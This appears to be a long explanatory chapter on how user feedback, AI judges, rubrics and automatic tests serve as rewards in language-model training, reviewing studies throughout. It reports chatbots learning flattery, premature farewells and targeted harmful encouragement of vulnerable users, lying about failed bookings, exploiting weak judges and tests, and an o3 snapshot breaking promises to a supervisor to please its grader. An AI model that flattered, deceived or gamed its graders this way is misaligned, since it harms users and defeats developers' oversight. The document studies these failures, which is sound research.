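Suppose a plain explanation pleases 60% of users, and 0.1% of those click the heart button. An affectionate farewell pleases 30%, but 0.5% of those click it. The explanation gets a heart from 0.06% of users and the farewell from 0.15%, so a reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will score the farewell higher.

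Whether users react also depends on the stage of the conversation and the activity. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model of thumbs-up reactions favored long answers over questions. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. Reaction rates differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict reactions from the activity alone. Paired comparisons avoid this last problem because both answers have the same prompt.

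When users supply the feedback, a policy can also learn to tailor its answers to the person judging them, because users reveal their opinions, mood and weaknesses in the conversation. A policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will read its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Each deployed version also draws new reactions from users, so the feedback loop can continue for as long as the product is in use.

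### Meta's live tests with hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied with it. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often were more likely to stay. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

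Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

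| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is convincing, though it amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is barely statistically significant (p = 0.034), and the test treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many. The safety score from Han and colleagues' own reward models also fell for both versions, which contradicts the statement in their introduction that the gains came while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

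The paper's clearest example of reward hacking involves the word "bye". Messages containing it were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, and the aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who were still talking. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

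But farewells explain little of the gain. If each additional "bye" message had twice the average chance of a heart, the extra farewells would account for only about 7% of the aggressive version's improvement. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The answers became more cheerful without becoming longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may want a warmer companion, in which case part of the gain is real. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, so this signal would not prevent answers that are warm but wrong.

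### Fifteen versions optimised for engagement

The *CharacterFlywheel* project ran a longer loop of this kind, in which Meta built 15 successive versions of its character chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta then ran week-long tests on live users to measure how often and how much people used the chatbot. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures.

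The exception, version 12, is a case of overoptimisation outside the laboratory, with users' engagement as the gold reward. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal traffic did so 43.7% of the time. The amount of use among real users fell by 2.9%, and emoji use had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues then tried to keep such win rates below 65%, and the next versions improved engagement again.

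Fresh data helped here too. A reward model trained on annotations up to mid-November 2024 predicted annotators' choices in a late-December batch 62% of the time. Adding that batch to its training raised the figure to 74%. In two otherwise identical training runs, prompts from the latest model's conversations led to 10.6% more use than older prompts did.

These results are good evidence for the optimists' claim that repeated rounds can correct reward-model error, and they come from a real product with millions of users. The training target was engagement, however. Nie and colleagues report side benefits, including fewer needless refusals, but none of their live tests measured whether using the chatbot more made people better off.

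They also found that user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, because the policy could exploit the biases described above. They used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation of the chat only to help choose examples for supervised training. Correcting the reward model didn't fully prevent unwanted habits either. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so the policy could gain nothing by adding any, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the policy copying the style of earlier turns. Since those turns came from previous versions of the chatbot, a habit can pass from one version to the next without being rewarded.

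### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised and agreed with users excessively. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

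OpenAI then published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this explanation relatively thin. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

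Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that seem safe individually can do harm together. Suppose the combined reward scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and three separate changes each reduce that lead by 0.15. The candid answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three it scores 0.05 lower, and training then makes flattery more common.

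The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small share of users who tested it seemed to like it. No evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

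The user test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so measured the same approval that the new reward was meant to increase. A model that had learned to flatter users would pass more easily than one that hadn't.

Outsiders can confirm the behavior itself, which is well documented. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, and it provided them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes an update that endorsed harmful ideas.

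The explanation for the flattery comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. Neither of the company's statements reports the obvious test of retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappears. It is also unclear how new the signal was. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who has since left OpenAI. He took the second statement to mean that OpenAI had added such a reward for the first time, and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. But the first statement describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Meta's randomised test makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, since a modest weight on hearts was enough to change a model's tone, but it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed to this particular failure.

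OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, try some models on volunteers first and announce even small updates. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when collecting feedback.

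### What people prefer and what happens to their judgement

Researchers have to measure something other than satisfaction to see whether satisfied users are worse off. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments that did this, with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who received sycophantic responses with the others.

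| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the adviser more and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more inclined to use it again. When they wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a non-sycophantic one.

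A warm, human-like tone did not affect how much the replies changed people's judgement, and neither did telling people that an AI system had written them. A developer who responds to complaints about sycophancy by removing gushing language might therefore leave most of the effect in place.

The conflict between approval and judgement is clearest in the imagined quarrels, which can be compared with an outside verdict. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Every reply either endorsed or disapproved of the user's actions, so the study does not show how a more neutral adviser would do. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not follow up on the relationships. Their participants all lived in the United States.

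Even so, the experiments make it possible to compare quality ratings with people's willingness to apologise for the same replies, which ordinary preference data can't do. The replies with higher ratings left people less willing to apologise, so if a developer used these ratings as a reward, training would favor those replies.

The result also casts doubt on the most natural fix, which is to optimise for users' longer-term responses. OpenAI said it would look to long-term satisfaction, and Han and colleagues suggest optimising for retention or trust in future. But sycophancy made Cheng and colleagues' participants more trusting and more eager to return. Using longer-term feedback helps only if users eventually notice the harm, and they may never notice it if the system has changed their preferences.

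### When only a few users are vulnerable

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether, if most users see through flattery, their ratings protect everyone else. Language models played the users and produced their ratings, so the experiments show what a policy learns from a given kind of feedback but not how many real people would give it.

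They built four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a temptation, such as drug use, and gives high ratings to a chatbot that encourages it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot's booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking, and is in a better mood for the rest of the conversation if they do it.
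- In *political-questions*, the user wants agreement.

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round it talked to the users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers.

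Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four environments. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful choices and endorsed extreme political views. Similar behavior emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the policy learned to identify them and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible, but the result held without those hints.

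The formula for the optimal policy explains why a large majority of sensible users offers so little protection. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement earns 1 more than good advice from them and 1 less from everyone else. A policy that couldn't tell users apart would face an average difference of −0.96, and with $\beta = 0.5$ its odds of giving the harmful reply would fall to about a seventh. But the optimum is separate for each prompt, and the prompt includes what users reveal about themselves. For vulnerable users the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and for the others they fall to about a seventh. The proportion of vulnerable users doesn't change the optimal odds for either group, only how quickly the policy learns to distinguish them.

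Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy-talk, even when such data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the obvious harm, but the model being trained learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that remained. In booking-assistance, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which GPT-4o-mini failed to filter out. For example,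 it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers call the action-advice setup unrealistic, and the users in all four environments behave as prompted. The targeting result depends less on realism than the other results do, because it requires only a few people who reward bad advice and give some sign that they do. Cheng and colleagues' findings suggest that rewarding unhelpful support is common. We don't know whether real users reveal enough for a policy to identify them, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations has much more information about its users than these policies had.

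### Public votes as a target

Developers also compete for users' votes on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. These votes avoid some of the problems with reactions, since both answers respond to the same prompt and the voter doesn't know which company's model wrote which answer. But the voter is still the person who asked the question, and usually votes right away.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. Selection like this raises scores even if no version is better than the rest. If 27 equally good models are each rated with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high.

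The votes are also useful for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Several of the researchers had a stake in the outcome because they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed the site had shown its models too rarely.

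They describe the result as overfitting to the Arena. The training experiment shows that a model can learn what Arena users ask and like, but a better score on Arena-style prompts doesn't by itself show that answers became worse elsewhere. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, not how well a model does on long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks follows from the design, because people voting quickly can't see the consequences of an answer. The claim about persuasion is too strong, since voters notice many obvious mistakes. The earlier finding that Arena voters favored answers that agreed even with invalid moral claims is a better reason not to treat a high rank as evidence of good judgement.

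### What only users can supply

One argument for user feedback is its scale. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. If each sent ten messages a week and reacted as rarely as Meta's users did, they would produce five million reactions a week, more than three times the total number of comparisons that Meta's annotators made for Llama 2.

Users also bring real tasks, and they know what they meant by their questions, whereas InstructGPT's annotators had to guess. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines express the priorities of whoever wrote the guidelines. A small workforce can't represent everyone who uses a global product, and it can miss basic problems. Meta's character chatbot often answered in English when people wrote to it in Hindi, and its reward model favored the English replies. Nie and colleagues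 found these failures in live conversations, then collected new annotations to correct them. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

In that example, users revealed the problem and annotators supplied the labels. The GPT-4o episode offers some support for dividing the work this way. Thumbs ratings may have helped cause the sycophancy, but user complaints helped expose it within two days of the full release, after the company's own tests had missed it. User feedback seems more trustworthy for detecting problems than as a reward, because a policy that isn't trained on complaints has no incentive to prevent them by deceiving people.

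Developers could also improve the reward by asking a random sample of users for ratings, so that the people who enjoy pressing hearts don't decide the result, and by asking a week later, when users know whether the advice worked. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, which should stop a model from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation. None of these changes would collect feedback from the other person in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. That person is also affected and might badly want an apology, but never sees the chatbot's answer and can't rate it.

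## Whether AI judges, rubrics and checkable answers avoid the problem

Annotators miss errors and users reward flattery, so developers increasingly take the reward from other sources. A language model can compare two answers against written principles or give each answer an overall score. It can also score an answer against a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer to a specific prompt should contain or avoid. If a question has a known answer, an ordinary program can check the result. These methods differ from the critics that help annotators because no person decides which answer is better.

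AI judges, rubrics and checkable answers are cheap to use. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI judge graded answers against rubrics for 50 steps at a total cost of about 12 dollars. These methods also don't suffer from fatigue, and they should be harder to sway with flattery. A judge that only has to decide whether an answer gives the right number of electors can ignore its tone, and a program that compares two numbers isn't affected by the rest of the answer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubrics also show which criteria an answer met, whereas a choice between two answers combines every criterion into one verdict.

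### One question, four rewards

Suppose someone asks how US presidential elections work and how many electors there are. A short answer correctly says that there are 538 electors and that a candidate needs 270 to win, but doesn't explain how states choose the electors. A long answer explains this well but wrongly gives the number of electors as 270.

With written principles, the developer shows an AI model both answers and a principle, such as "prefer the more honest answer". The model's choice replaces the annotator's in the preference data, and the developer trains a reward model on that data as usual. If the AI model picks the short answer 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a reward 0.85 higher than the other's.

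Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), AI labels covered harmlessness while people still labelled helpfulness. Researchers later tried self-rewarding models, which judge their own answers and train on those judgments. Newer work tends to replace the general list of principles with a separate rubric for each prompt.

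An AI judge that gives overall marks does not need to compare answers. It might give the long answer 8 out of 10 because of its detail, and the short one 6.

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, recording $s_k$ as 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric could reward an answer for giving 538 as the total number of electors (weight 5), saying that 270 are needed to win (weight 3) and explaining how states choose electors (weight 2). The short answer would then earn 0.8 and the long one 0.2.

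An automatic check extracts the total that the answer states and compares it with 538.

| Source of the reward | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | 0.85 ahead | – |
| AI judge's overall mark | 6/10 | 8/10 |
| Rubric | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Automatic check | 1 | 0 |

People still make many of the decisions behind these numbers. With weights of 2, 2 and 6 instead of 5, 3 and 2, the long answer would beat the short one by 0.6 to 0.4, and a teacher might well prefer those weights. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, a public medical test. Language models write many of the rubrics that developers use in training, but *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) notes that the methods for generating them often depend on reference answers or preference labels. Somebody also has to write the principles and the tests. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026)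 therefore extends to constitutional AI some of the usual criticism of RLHF, which begins with whose feedback it uses.

Two different things can go wrong. Let $v$ be the reward that the judge or program gives, and $c$ the reward that a faultless application of the same principles, rubric or test would give. With human intent, $h$, on the same scale,

$$v - h = (v - c) + (c - h)$$

If a judge sees "270" in the long answer and wrongly marks the criterion about winning as met, the answer's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This is an error in $v - c$, and a better judge would remove it. A better judge would not fix a rubric with badly chosen weights, which is an error in $c - h$, because it would only apply those weights more accurately.

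### AI labels against human labels

AI judges agree with people's labels about as often as people agree with one another. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B on pairs of answers that people had already chosen between. When the model scored each answer separately, it gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen 79% of the time for summaries, 74% for helpfulness and 82% for harmlessness. When it compared the two answers directly, it agreed with people 73%, 68% and 60% of the time. In early OpenAI and Anthropic projects, people agreed with one another about 63% to 77% of the time.

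Liu and colleagues conclude that training on AI labels can match training on human labels for summaries and dialogue. *RLTHF* (2025) supports this for summaries but not for dialogue. It trained policies on each kind of label and measured how often each policy's answers beat those of the model before preference training.

| Labels | Win rate, Anthropic's dialogue data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
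| From GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| From people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On dialogue, the AI labels produced no improvement. Human labels did better in this test even though the judge was itself a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which one might expect to favor AI labels. Correcting AI labels with human ones on a selected 6 to 7% of the data gave higher win rates than using either kind of label alone.

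*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also found that people guiding a language model produced labels with higher agreement than people or the model did alone, especially on objective questions, where the model could use tools to check facts. The annotators working alone had no such tools, so the comparison partly measures the value of looking things up.

Average agreement doesn't show how easily a policy could exploit the disagreements. AI judges are attractive partly because they are consistent, but consistency can make exploitation worse. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one opens by naming a government website. If 20% of annotators are always swayed by this and the rest are indifferent, that answer wins 60% of its comparisons and its reward is 0.41 higher. An AI judge with the same weakness might choose it 99% of the time, making its reward 4.6 higher. With $\beta = 1$, training on the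 annotators' labels multiplies the odds of that opening by 1.5, while training on the judge's labels multiplies them by 99.

Some of these weaknesses are crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges would mark nearly empty replies as correct, even when given a reference solution, and that policies in training could learn to exploit this. Retraining the judges on such replies made them much more robust. Optimists expect fresh labels from people to make the same kind of repair, which is easy in this case because anyone can see that an empty reply is wrong.

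### Rubrics under training pressure

Rubrics seem to work better than a single overall mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on rubric scores clearly outperformed training on an AI judge's overall ratings. But this doesn't show that rubrics outperform a reward model trained on people's choices.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checked its gains with human annotators who didn't know which policy had written each answer. By majority vote, they preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, and called the rest ties. A majority of AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% and the original on 13.3%. The annotators picked a winner less often than the AI judges but favored the same policy. They were not experts, and the test was small.

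*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on exploitation. At Scale AI, a data-labelling company, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter open model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to apply the rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

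| Judge used in training | Agreement with panel (medical, science) | Newly earned credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83%, 76% | Medical: rose from 39% to 65%. Science: rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92%, 92% | Medical: 15–21%. Science: 19–28%. No upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes in the policy's favor as the strong judge, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, read in claims the answers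 did not make, or gave credit for being on the right topic.

So a better judge removes most of $v - c$. To examine $c - h$, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model, with and without the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

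The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

An AI panel judged that quality had fallen in this test, and no human experts compared the policies. But earlier tests found that AI evaluators tend to favor verbose answers, which makes the panel's preference for the shorter originals more convincing. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, and they did not rebalance the rubrics to see whether the problem would disappear.

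Training with rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In the *Autorubric* run, the number of validation answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 while average length fell by a third. The rubrics tested whether the model had followed instructions, so extra facts probably earned less credit. However, these results come from the best of ten checkpoints, and a check with a second judge was inconclusive.

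Rubrics do not reliably prevent flattery either. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with rubrics have shown sycophancy, verbosity and praise for their own answers. Developers can add criteria as new habits appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) automates this by having a language model compare the current policy's answers with those of a control policy and write new criteria from the differences. This method has the same limit as labelling fresh outputs, because the model that writes the criteria has to notice what went wrong.

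### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

A model that judges its own answers may reward its own misconceptions. Take the extreme case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With $\beta = 1$ and the current model as the reference, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y|x)} = \pi_t(y|x)^2$$

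so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model gives 270 as the total in 60% of its answers and 538 in the rest, the wrong figure's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. A model that began with 60% for the correct figure would improve just as quickly. Self-judging of this kind makes a model more confident in whatever it already tends to say, which helps on questions where it is usually right.

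Real AI judges do more than report their confidence, and a model may recognise a mistake it would have made while writing. Using a judge from the same family is also a less extreme case than having a policy judge itself. But models that learned from similar data are likely to share some errors, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

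Researchers therefore also use judges from other model families. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family, and treats a large gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. The paper cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth. If both judges had learned the same misconception, the gap would stay small.

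### Annotators who ask a language model

Human labels may also contain a model's opinions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who hire online workers to write free-text responses. Of the 100 who had done this, 44 had noticed responses written by a language model. The true share of affected projects could be higher, because researchers have no reliable way to detect such text. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that around a third of workers used language models. These figures don't cover preference labels, where workers may be less tempted to use a model because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph.

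If about a third of annotators copy a chatbot's choices, they can change which answer wins. Suppose annotators who judge for themselves choose a fluent wrong answer 40% of the time, while a popular chatbot recommends it 80% of the time. If 35% of annotators copy the chatbot, the wrong answer wins 54% of comparisons instead of 40%. To the developer, the labels would look like ordinary human labels and cost the same.

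Annotators who only consult a model can also shift toward its answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community discussions, with or without suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions didn't save time. On the main dataset, people spent 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly toward the model's.

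Schroeder and colleagues found that the models scored higher at labelling when evaluated against assisted labels than against unassisted ones. Training data could hide a problem in the same way, because a reward model would appear to predict human choices better if those choices had come to resemble a model's. However, the labelling task had no single right answer, so the shift in labels doesn't show that people's judgements got worse. Where there are facts to look up, as in the Skywork project, the same influence may make labels more accurate.

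### What a correct test leaves out

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge where possible, checking the final answer to a mathematical problem or running tests on code the model has written. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning when it trained its R1 model, because it had found that such reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

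If the program is correct, $v$ equals $c$ on every answer, however fluent it is. The remaining gap is $c - h$, the difference between passing the test and doing what people wanted. In the earlier example, an answer that gives 538 electors and then says that Congress appoints them passes the check. A mathematical answer with the right result can also pass when the reasoning above it is wrong or invented, because the program reads only the last line.

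Gaps in a test matter most on hard problems. Every answer that passes gets the same reward, so optimal training makes passing answers more likely without changing their proportions. Suppose the tests let through 1% of wrong programs. If the model initially solves a problem 20% of the time, about 4% of its passing programs are wrong. If it solves a harder problem once in a thousand attempts, 91% of its passing programs are wrong, and training will mostly reinforce those. Tests that let through only one wrong program in 10,000 would reduce this to 9%. A developer who moves to harder problems as the model improves therefore needs better tests to keep the share of wrong programs from rising.

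Tests can work correctly and still miss what the developer intended. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding agents at the Chinese company Xiaomi, when assigned to repair a bug, sometimes found the project's published fix and based their own on it. That might satisfy a user who only wants the bug gone, but the reward was meant to teach the model to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Xiaomi responded by removing the later history of each project from the training environment.

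Automatic checks also leave out many things that people care about. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language, which made it more readable but slightly lowered performance. A program could check which language R1 used, but somebody had to decide that readability was worth the loss. No such program exists for judging bereavement advice or the tone of a letter, so developers return to rubrics, AI judges or people.

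### When reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of test may also cheat on others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to hack verifiable rewards in one environment also did so on two other sets of coding problems. They cheated less often on the harder set, where it was probably also harder to cheat successfully.

Anthropic studied a more worrying kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), where "production" refers to the training environments a company uses for its actual models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite it as showing that rewarding unintended behavior can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behavior on prompts unlike those in training. The damage can therefore extend beyond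 bad code. If a model learns to treat winning approval and doing the task properly as different goals, it can apply that lesson to almost any request.

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. It tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking the shortcut no longer means defying the developer. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting can still lead to bad generalisation. The Anthropic result shows what can happen once training has reinforced reward hacking, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary training runs reinforce it, or that a few undetected cheats would have the same effect.

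### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published experiments in July 2026. They distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that works out what its grader will reward and does that, which they call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can learn a particular cheat by habit without any idea of a grader.

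When the grader is right, ordinary tests can't separate a model that does the task from a reward-seeker that predicts the grader. If a grader judges 1,000 answers exactly as the developer would, both models can score 1,000. If the grader is wrong about 10 of them, the model that does the task scores 990, while a reward-seeker that predicts the grader perfectly still scores 1,000. Training on that grader would then favor the reward-seeker.

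Simply telling a model what its grader wants doesn't settle the matter, because capable models may recognise the test and answer accordingly. The researchers instead trained copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that described what different authorities preferred. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain feature and that OpenAI's leadership wants its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy shows the feature in a fraction $p_1$ of its outputs and the second in a fraction $p_2$, the measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

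$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The measure is positive when the copies favor the grader's taste over what users want. The documents need to describe a conflict between the two, because a well-meaning model might otherwise adopt the grader's taste on the assumption that users shared it.

They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during a training run before any safety training. Most tests involved harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the evidence for an increase was mixed.

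Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

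A model that followed its developers would show the opposite pattern. The late snapshot chose what the grader rewarded in both conditions, and $\Delta$ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 between the two snapshots. The late snapshot had broken the promise almost 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

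Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained two of these models to cheat on coding tests. On one programming habit, the first shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

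The findings about o3 come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The snapshots are also not the model that OpenAI released. Training on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

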